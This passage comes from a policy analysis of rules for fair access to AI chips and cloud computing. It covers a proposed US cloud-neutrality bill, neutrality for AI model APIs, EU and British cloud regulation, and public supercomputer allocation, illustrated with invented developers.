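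The bill also bans clouds from giving affiliated customers priority when capacity is short. Ramzanali's own summary describes this more broadly, as a ban on priority for "preferred customers". Under the bill's narrower wording, if a cloud favoured an unaffiliated developer, a developer who lost out would have to rely on the general rule and show that it was similarly situated.

**Published terms.** Each cloud would have to post all its prices and discounts on its website, along with its policies on refusing service and on priority. It would not have to publish its contracts or a record of who asked for chips and who received them. A cloud could therefore post a vague policy on priority while giving Alder first claim on its chips in a private contract. The bill also lacks an opt-in right, so Birch could not claim Alder's terms without suing.

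**Separation from AI.** One year after becoming law, the bill would bar a cloud provider from owning, controlling or having a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models or applications. The same ban would apply to software sold as an online service. A cloud provider could still use AI to improve its own operations. The separated companies could not share directors or staff, a restriction similar to what Justice Lamar wanted for the Lackawanna railway and its coal company.

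Amazon would have to part with its cloud business, which earns about 60 per cent of its operating income. Ramzanali argues that this need not hurt shareholders, because Amazon would be exchanging one asset for another, and some analysts think the two businesses would be worth more separately.

The separation might still allow a small investment. Ramzanali puts Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 per cent, below the threshold for control. Google's cloud could perhaps keep such a stake if it gave up any influence over Anthropic and access to Anthropic's sensitive information. The neutrality rule would still apply to Anthropic as a customer, because that rule covers investments of any size.

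### Knowing who the customer is

The bill would also give the Commerce Department 90 days to finish a rule, proposed in January 2024, that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department wrote the rule to prevent misuse of computing power, following orders from Presidents Trump and Biden. The proposed rule also required reports on the training of large AI models, but Ramzanali would drop that requirement, which some civil society groups had called unworkable and unrelated to proven risks.

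Verified identities could help to enforce equal access, although the rule has a different purpose. An inspector could find that five accounts with apparently separate discounts all belonged to Alder, or that a reseller was passing most of its chips to one developer. But the rule covers only foreign customers, so it would not help if Alder and Birch were both American. It also would not require providers to record what a customer paid, what it asked for or how long it waited.

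Identity records also give the cloud more information about its resellers' customers. The ban on using customer information for other purposes should reduce the risk this creates, since it would apply to whatever the cloud learned about those customers' use of its service.

### Enforcement and triple damages

The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the bill. Anyone it protects could also sue for three times their losses, plus legal costs. Companies controlled by foreign adversaries could not sue.

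Triple damages would make a secret favour much riskier. In the invented example, Alder's rebate left Birch paying 60 cents more for each of 5 million chip-hours. If a court treated that difference as Birch's loss, the supplier would owe Birch $9 million for a $3 million rebate. Even if Birch had only a one in three chance of discovering the rebate and winning, the supplier's expected damages would equal the rebate. The damages would also grow with the harm, unlike Minnesota's daily fines on Qwest.

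However, private lawsuits depend on customers who know about the favour and are willing to challenge their supplier. Birch might not sue the only company with chips to rent. Qwest gave customers discounts in return for their silence, and the bill does not specifically ban such deals. It also lacks the regulator that the Open Markets Institute proposes, which would inspect clouds routinely.

### A cash rebate

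The bill deals well with a cloud company that charges Alder $15 million and later returns $3 million. The rebate substantially affects what Alder pays, so the company could not legally give it to Alder while refusing it to a similarly situated Birch. If the rebate depended on how much Alder bought, it would also be an illegal volume discount, and leaving it off the company's published price list would be a further violation.

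The duty to publish prices is the most useful of these rules. As under the Elkins Act, an inspector could check Alder's payments against the published prices without having to decide whether Alder and Birch were alike.

A $3 million fee for "evaluating" chips would be harder to judge. It would be illegal if it were really a discount, but the bill contains no test for a fair fee, so a court might have to borrow the Hepburn Act's standard of a just and reasonable payment.

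### Shares given to a large buyer

Suppose a cloud company gives Alder shares in itself in return for renting a large amount of computing power. The bill should treat the shares as a discount, because they affect what Alder effectively pays. The separation rule could also apply to the deal. If the shares gave Alder influence over the cloud company's strategy, Alder would itself become a covered provider and would be barred from developing AI models.

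The bill probably does not cover AMD's warrants, because AMD sells chips and the bill defines cloud products as computing that customers use over a network. A lawyer could argue that the clause on prices is broader, since it does not repeat the words "infrastructure as a service", but the whole section is most naturally read as protecting cloud users. On that reading, AMD could give OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars and refuse them to a smaller buyer.

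OpenAI could also earn the AMD shares through a cloud that bought the chips on its behalf. The cloud could comply with the bill by charging OpenAI and Birch the same rent, but the shares would still lower OpenAI's real cost. To prevent this, Congress would have to extend the bill to chip makers, or at least to payments they make to a cloud's customers.

### A neocloud told whom to serve

Suppose that Nvidia tells a neocloud not to rent chips to Birch. The neocloud would break the law if it turned Birch away in favour of similarly situated developers, because the bill has no exception for orders from a supplier. It would have to choose between a lawsuit from Birch and the loss of its next delivery of chips from Nvidia.

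Nvidia could be liable too, even where it owned no shares in a neocloud. Its reported power to approve or reject a neocloud's customers arguably lets it affect the neocloud's strategic decisions, which would give it a beneficial interest and make it a covered provider under the bill. Access to the neocloud's customer list might be enough, since that is competitively sensitive information.

But this would have much larger consequences than banning providers from choosing their customers. As a covered provider, Nvidia would have to give up any business that sold or used AI models, and its planned purchase of Hugging Face could become illegal. Read literally, the definition also covers a bank that examines a neocloud's contracts before lending to it. The bank would then have to stop using AI entirely, because the only exception is for improving a provider's cloud operations, and the bank has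 no cloud operations. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, which might also exclude Nvidia.

Nvidia could also influence neoclouds without giving orders. If it sent fewer chips to those that served Birch, the others would soon understand what it wanted. The bill does not regulate how Nvidia divides chips among clouds, so an inspector would have to show that Nvidia was using deliveries to influence the neoclouds' strategy. Requiring Nvidia to treat clouds alike, as Narechania and Sitaraman suggest, would be simpler.

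### Who is similarly situated?

The bill does not define similarly situated users or require an agency to define them. Suppose Alder wants 10,000 chips for three years and Birch wants 1,000 for six months, and the cloud gives Alder its chips at once but makes Birch wait. The cloud could argue that Alder's larger, longer order made it a different kind of customer. Birch could answer that this would let any cloud put its biggest customers first. The ban on volume discounts settles the question for price but not for access.

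Unlike the older telephone test, the bill has no separate step in which a company can show that different terms were reasonable. A cloud with a good reason for treating Birch differently, such as unpaid bills, would have to argue that Birch was not similarly situated. Judges would probably accept obvious cases, but clouds would have to use that one phrase to defend every legitimate difference in cost, credit and risk. The first few lawsuits would determine much of the law's meaning.

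### Private clouds and leased campuses

Ramzanali deliberately leaves out private clouds, in which a company uses its own computers. The bill does this by defining providers as only those who "offer" cloud computing. Companies of all sizes run private clouds, and he thinks most of them do not distort the market. He accepts that the exclusion would let a developer such as Meta combine data centres and AI models in one company.

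It is less clear whether the bill covers a whole campus that one company builds for another. The bill uses the government's standard definition of cloud computing, a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain on demand and release quickly. A campus that Alder leases for 15 years is not shared, and Alder cannot release it quickly. If Alder also manages the machines, the campus fits the definition of infrastructure as a service even less well, because under that definition the customer does not control the underlying equipment. OpenAI's Stargate venture could raise this problem.

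A cloud provider with 100,000 chips could exploit this gap by leasing a building with 90,000 of them to Alder and renting out the other 10,000 at posted prices. Birch would get equal treatment only in access to those 10,000. Congress could close the gap by covering anyone who supplies AI computing to another company for payment, whether they rent it by the hour or lease a whole building. It would then have to decide whether to cover a landlord who provides only land, power and cooling.

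### Neutrality for AI models

In a January 2026 report, Ramzanali and Rajan extended the idea of cloud neutrality to AI models. Application developers often rent access to a model such as Anthropic's Claude through an API, which connects one company's software to another's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of spending on such access in 2025, according to figures the report cites. All three also sell applications that compete with their customers'.

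Their main example is Windsurf, an AI coding tool. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. In early May, news outlets reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to some Claude models in five days. Some users left for competing tools.

Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic wanted to support customers who would keep working with it, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had another motive to weaken Windsurf because it had its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's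 chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest.

Both reasons could be true, but they would matter differently under a neutrality rule. If Anthropic lacked capacity, it had to turn someone away, and an inspector could check whether it was accepting similar new customers that week. Kaplan's comment concerns who was about to own Windsurf. Under the 1911 rule on freight forwarders, a railway could not charge more because of who owned the goods. However, carrying the goods did not risk helping a competitor study the railway's most valuable product.

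In January 2026, press reports suggested that Anthropic had also restricted the use of Claude by xAI, a competing AI developer that had used it through Cursor, an independent coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan do not report Anthropic's reasons, but they point out that it blocked a customer of its customer. Anthropic had influenced whom Cursor, an intermediary, could serve with Claude.

Their draft rule forbids "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. It applies whether a company discriminates "directly or indirectly", wording that the cloud bill lacks and that would help with a case like xAI's. It explicitly covers customers that have invested in the model company or in which the model company has invested. Unlike the cloud bill, it does not ban volume discounts, and companies could sell different levels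 of service at different prices.

Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That seems likely if Anthropic's only reason was a competitor's plan to buy Windsurf, but less certain if Anthropic was short of capacity. The specific ban on giving affiliates priority might not apply, because the customers Anthropic kept may have had no financial tie to it. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to prefer customers who were likely to stay.

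### Would a ban on volume discounts waste money?

A large customer on a long contract can be cheaper to serve. Suppose a cloud charges small customers $3.00 per chip-hour and Alder $2.70, because Alder's order saves it 30 cents per chip-hour in selling costs and idle chips. Alder buys half the chip-hours and the small customers together buy the rest. If the cloud had to charge everyone the same price, it could collect the same revenue at $2.85. Small customers would then pay 15 cents less per chip-hour, and Alder 15 cents more.

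But Alder might then leave. If it could run its own data centre for $2.75 per chip-hour, more than the old price but less than the new one, it would build one. Its computing would move to a private cloud, which the bill would not cover, and the remaining customers would go back to paying $3.00. AT&T created its bulk discount in 1961 because large customers had a similar choice.

The ban on committed-spend discounts could also make new data centres harder to finance, because neoclouds use lower prices to win the long contracts that lenders want. If those prices counted as committed-spend discounts, neoclouds could no longer offer them, though they could still ask for long commitments.

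Ramzanali replies that the present discounts are private and make it expensive for customers to switch. Those are good reasons to publish discounts and limit penalties for leaving, but weaker reasons to ban a published discount that matches a real saving. A cloud rule could allow such discounts, as the railway regulator allowed the carload rate. A regulator would still have to check the saving and make sure that others besides Alder could reach the threshold.

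### Would companies build fewer data centres?

In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forcing a company to share its facilities may reduce the incentive to invest, both for that company and for its competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that unregulated clouds can also discourage investment. Investors may avoid a start-up if a cloud company could copy the start-up's product or charge it more than the cloud company charges its own business. They argue that nondiscrimination and separation rules for telephone lines helped internet companies grow.

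The internet is good evidence of the benefits to companies that use a network, but weaker evidence about who will pay for a new one, since much of the telephone network already existed and its regulators allowed owners a return. AI companies still have to build many of the data centres they need. However, the sample bill limits only how differently a cloud treats its customers, not how much it charges, so during a shortage a cloud could still earn a high return by charging everyone a high price. The ban on discounts for long commitments and the loss of AI businesses seem more likely to deter investment than the general rule of equal treatment.

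### When may a cloud refuse a customer?

A neutrality rule also needs to let companies refuse service on security grounds. The draft for AI models would not require companies to serve entities that foreign adversaries control, or those on American sanctions and export-control lists. It also has an exception for fraud and security incidents, but the wording is faulty. Read literally, it means that the law does not require companies to protect against such threats, when it should mean that the law does not prevent them from doing so.

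The cloud bill has no matching list. Ramzanali's summary limits the duty to "lawful and reasonable use", but those words do not appear in the bill's neutrality section. Another section preserves existing laws, so a cloud could still refuse a customer that export rules barred it from serving, but its right to refuse one that merely seemed suspicious would be less certain.

Nie and colleagues, by contrast, argue that cloud companies should not decide alone which services can exist. They cite Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon said Parler could not effectively remove content that encouraged violence. A workable rule could let a cloud company suspend a customer immediately but require it to give written reasons for a regulator to review quickly. This would protect Birch from being suspended on a false security pretext, without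 making the cloud company wait to act during an attack.

### Would supervision cost too much?

A nondiscrimination rule could lead to many disputes over whether two customers wanted the same thing, because providers such as Amazon sell a long list of products that customers can combine in many ways. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that supervision is difficult, which is why they value separation. But a regulator would still have to examine deals with outside developers after separation, which would also break up three of the world's largest companies to remove one source of favouritism.

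A narrower rule would be cheaper. Congress could start with large clusters of AI chips, where shortages do the most harm and there are fewer contracts to compare. A regulator could collect the price, order date, delivery date and owner for each large contract, then investigate the unusual ones. This would miss favouritism in ordinary cloud services, but customers of those services usually have more alternatives.

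### Bills in Congress

Recent bills address related problems. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Klobuchar again introduced a bill on competition among online platforms, and the industry again opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). An earlier proposal, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have banned large platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but regulators would first have had to designate each platform.

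The Cloud Security Act, also from June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). It would not require them to serve anyone or to treat customers alike.

Representative Greg Landsman plans to combine several data-centre proposals into one bill after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, reports that the bill would cover electricity costs, water use, land, and secrecy agreements with public officials. Less secrecy might reveal which developer a new campus was for, but the plan would not give other developers a right to rent space there.

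## European and British rules on cloud and public computing power

Neither the EU nor Britain gives AI developers a general right to rent chips on the same terms as their competitors. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider, and its Digital Markets Act may soon restrict Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Britain has so far relied on voluntary promises from the same two companies. The EU also helps pay for supercomputers and allocates its share of their computing time under published rules. This is closer to equal access than anything it requires of private clouds.

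### The right to leave a cloud

The Data Act's rules on cloud services have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months.

Until 12 January 2027, a cloud provider can charge a departing customer only what the move costs the provider, and after that date it can charge nothing for the move. A customer that uses two clouds at once may still have to pay the cost of sending data between them.

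Suppose Birch stores 500 terabytes with a cloud provider that used to charge 5 cents a gigabyte to move data out, when the transfer cost the provider 1 cent. Birch would have paid $25,000 in transfer fees to leave. It would now pay $5,000, and nothing from 12 January.

The Act allows penalties for ending a contract early, but providers must disclose them before the customer signs. If Birch had $10 million left to pay under a take-or-pay commitment, and the penalty was 30 per cent of that, leaving would cost it $3 million. The Act also exempts services built mostly to one customer's specifications from several duties, including the limits on switching charges. A cluster that a cloud provider designed for a single developer might qualify.

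More fundamentally, no other cloud has to accept Birch as a customer. Birch could leave its provider within about three months and find that every competitor had sold out. Customers who switch do free up some chips, but their old provider chooses who gets them next. Switching rights are therefore most useful when chips are plentiful and clouds have to compete for customers.

### How the Digital Markets Act would apply to a cloud

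The European Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act on 18 November 2025. Neither cloud met the Act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. In June 2026 it provisionally found that both clouds were such gateways. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission cited their size, the difficulty of switching, and their AI tools and partnerships, which it called a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud.

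Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* that Amazon replied that the Act's burden could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft said the Commission had overlooked Google's growth. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission had planned to decide in November. The decision was still pending in early December.

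Several of the Act's duties would suit cloud services. A gatekeeper cannot use its business customers' private data to compete with them, so Amazon could not study a developer's use of its cloud to improve a competing model. A gatekeeper also cannot set disproportionate conditions for ending a service or stop customers from reporting violations to the authorities. The ban on stopping reports might cover discounts given in return for silence, like those Qwest gave its competitors.

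The Act's limit on self-preferencing mainly covers rankings. It could stop a cloud provider from listing its own models above an independent developer's in its marketplace, but it does not require the provider to share chips fairly between that developer and its own AI team.

Article 6(12) of the Act comes closest to an equal-access rule. It requires fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory conditions of access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission can extend such a duty to clouds after a market investigation, without a new law. In November 2025 it began a separate inquiry into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing, and planned to finish that inquiry within 18 months.

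Even if Article 6(12) were extended, it might leave a large gap, because it covers a gatekeeper's general conditions of access. A cloud could publish fair conditions for ordinary customers while negotiating a private contract with Alder for a whole cluster. The Commission would have to decide whether the duty covered individual contracts and how a cloud should divide chips when it didn't have enough.

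### Would the anti-circumvention article catch Cedar?

Article 13 of the Act is meant to stop gatekeepers from evading their duties. A company cannot split up a service to stay below the numerical thresholds. A gatekeeper also cannot undermine its duties by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means, or give worse service to customers who use their rights under the Act.

Article 13 protects only the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7, although its wording seems broad enough to cover a favoured intermediary. None of those duties requires a cloud to charge two outside developers the same price. If a designated cloud sells its chip-hours to Cedar, which resells them to Alder at $2.40 and to Birch at $3.60, the cloud has not evaded any duty under the Act, even if it planned the arrangement to favour Alder.

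The result would be different if the cloud provider gave Birch's private data to Cedar so that Cedar could build a competing model for the provider's benefit. The provider has a duty not to use that data against Birch, and it would be using Cedar to get around that duty. If the provider controlled Cedar, the two would count as one business under the Act. If it owned only a small stake in Cedar, the Commission would probably have to rely on Article 13 and show how the provider was involved.

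Article 13 could therefore be much more useful if the Commission extended the nondiscrimination duty to clouds. The Commission could then argue that a cloud had undermined this duty by giving Cedar a cheap loan so that Cedar would favour Alder. The Commission would still need to find the loan and connect it to Cedar's prices. The Act would not cover how Nvidia allocates chips among clouds, because selling chips is not one of the services it regulates.

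### What the British inquiry found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. According to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, and the CMA expected their strong positions to last.

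Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed cloud provider each year. The CMA partly blamed transfer fees, which were most burdensome for small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Technical differences between clouds also made it expensive to move software and retrain staff.

The CMA also objected to how Microsoft licensed Windows Server and other business software. Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charged customers on its own cloud. Suppose Microsoft charges Amazon £12 for a licence and its own cloud customers £10, and the computing costs £20 on either cloud. Amazon then has to charge £32 to cover its costs, while Microsoft can charge £30.

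Making Microsoft charge its own cloud £12 would not fully solve this, because Microsoft would be paying itself, just as a railway that carried its own coal paid the freight charges to itself. A regulator would also have to check that Microsoft's final price covered both the £12 and the cost of the computing.

### Committed-spend discounts and AI chips

The CMA was less worried about committed-spend discounts. Its early *Committed spend agreements working paper* had raised the concern that these agreements tie work a customer can easily move to work it cannot. Suppose a customer buys £10 million of cloud services a year at list prices and could move only £2 million of that to a competitor. Its provider offers 10 per cent off everything if it buys the full £10 million, so it pays £9 million.

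If the customer moves the £2 million of work, it loses the discount and pays £8 million for the rest. A competitor would have to charge less than £1 million, half the list price, to save the customer any money. The competitor must therefore match, on a fifth of the work, the £1 million discount that the incumbent spread across the whole contract.

The final report nevertheless found that other providers could compete profitably against these agreements, and so the agreements did not harm competition in their current form. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, argued that smaller clouds could not realistically compete for customers with long commitments. In the CMA's *Appendix V The impact of CSAs on competition a qualitative analysis*, some customers also said they used certain services only to reach their spending targets, which suggests waste.

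The CMA was asking whether the discounts kept out competing clouds, not whether Alder and Birch could get the same discount for the same commitment. A discount can be unfair to Birch even if it doesn't harm a competing cloud such as Google.

The CMA found that renting out AI chips had little effect on competition in cloud infrastructure, because chip rental could not replace ordinary computing and only a few customers, mainly AI developers, used it. This finding is little evidence of whether those developers got chips on fair terms. The CMA also found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, whereas the Commission called AI decisive a year later. The market may have changed in that year, or the two regulators may have weighed the evidence differently.

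### Voluntary promises instead of designation

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board decided not to start investigations into giving them this status. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that it expected faster results from working with the companies, and that it could still use its formal powers later.

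Amazon and Microsoft agreed to give British customers who switch providers at least 180 days to move their data out for free. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90. Customers also qualify if they move only one service. Both promised to charge no more than cost when customers use several clouds, and to write these rights into their British contracts.

Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, notes that the decision departed from the inquiry's recommendation and raised doubts about whether the CMA was doing enough. Putting the promises into contracts partly addresses these doubts, because customers can enforce their own contracts. But the companies chose what to offer, and none of their promises covers scarce chips or equal prices.

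The board did find too little progress on Microsoft's software licensing, and the CMA opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software in May. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it must decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, CMA, 2026). It also said in October that it might still open a full investigation of cloud services, and promised another update in spring 2027.

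### Who gets time on public supercomputers

The EU buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The EU receives a share of each machine's time in proportion to what it paid, and the countries involved allocate the rest under their own rules. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical help for AI developers.

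Researchers and companies based in the EU or other participating countries can apply for the EU's share of computing time. Start-ups and other small companies can get time for AI innovation free. EuroHPC gives out small trial allocations in order of application. A faster route offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, and experts assess applications for larger amounts.

Fifty thousand chip-hours is enough to run about 23 chips day and night for three months. At the invented price of $3.00 per chip-hour, it would be worth $150,000. This could help a start-up adapt an existing model, but it is far too little to train a leading one.

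These rules also limit favouritism. EuroHPC grants time for a described project, so a company cannot treat its allocation as stock to resell. An inspector could compare successful and rejected applications against published criteria, which nobody outside Nvidia can do for Nvidia's allocations. Reviewers still have to use judgement, and two of them may disagree about which project deserves a large allocation.

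The EU's definition of a small company makes it harder for a large company to use a small one as a front. Once an investor owns 25 per cent of a company, the company generally has to count part of the investor's staff as its own. Suppose a cloud company with 10,000 employees owns 30 per cent of a start-up with 50. The start-up has to count another 3,000 employees, which puts it well over the limit of 250. If the cloud company owns only 20 per cent, the start-up counts none of them. A favoured partner could therefore still qualify as small if its investor kept its stake below 25 per cent.

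### Who would control a gigafactory?

The EU also plans mostly privately owned "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Under rules adopted in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its contribution.

If the public paid 34 per cent of the cost and got 34 per cent of the computing time, private investors would control the rest, equivalent to 66,000 chips. Rules on public access time would not cover those chips, so the investors could rent them all to one developer unless the funding agreement prevented it.

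The public could also subsidise a favoured developer by accepting too little computing time for its money. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the investors pay €2.64 billion. If the public takes only 20 per cent of the time, the investors receive capacity that cost €3.2 billion, a gain of €560 million. They could pass some of this gain to a developer they own.

The EU exemption for state aid to research facilities offers a better model. An owner that uses the exemption must charge market prices and open the facility to several users on transparent, nondiscriminatory terms. A company that paid at least 10 per cent of the investment can get better terms, but only in proportion to its contribution, and the owner must publish those terms. Gigafactories cost far more than the exemption allows, but the Commission could attach similar conditions when it approves their funding.

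### CERRE's case for restraint

*What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) argues that regulators should be cautious about imposing broad new duties on AI companies and their suppliers. Meyers and Bourreau wrote the report for the think tank CERRE, with support from Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. CERRE says its funders are not responsible for the findings.

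Meyers and Bourreau accept that one company appears to dominate the design of AI chips and that a few companies have a very strong position in renting them out. But they think market shares understate competition, because challengers are attracting large investments and nobody knows which technologies will succeed. A broad rule could discourage that investment or lock in today's business models. They therefore consider a general intervention in chip design premature and want regulators to examine chip suppliers' practices case by case.

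Some later events support them. AMD won large orders from OpenAI and Meta, and Amazon agreed to supply OpenAI with its own chips. If these competitors keep growing, a complicated rule for dividing Nvidia's chips could be out of date before regulators learn to enforce it.

However, new suppliers help a small developer only if they have chips to spare, and AMD's large orders came from two of the biggest buyers. Investment figures can show that many companies are trying to enter the market, but not whether an existing supplier made Birch wait because it had invested in Alder. An earlier CERRE paper also found that the hyperscalers appeared to win an even larger share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers.

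Meyers and Bourreau also say that the problems regulators had identified concerned how the market might develop rather than past conduct. That seems too strong, because FTC staff had described restrictive contracts and long waits for chips six months before the CERRE report. A year after the report, Nvidia was reported to require its approval of some clouds' customers, which is the sort of practice they would want regulators to examine.

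Case-by-case review also depends on evidence that regulators mostly lack, so even this cautious approach would require large suppliers to keep records of their orders and deliveries.
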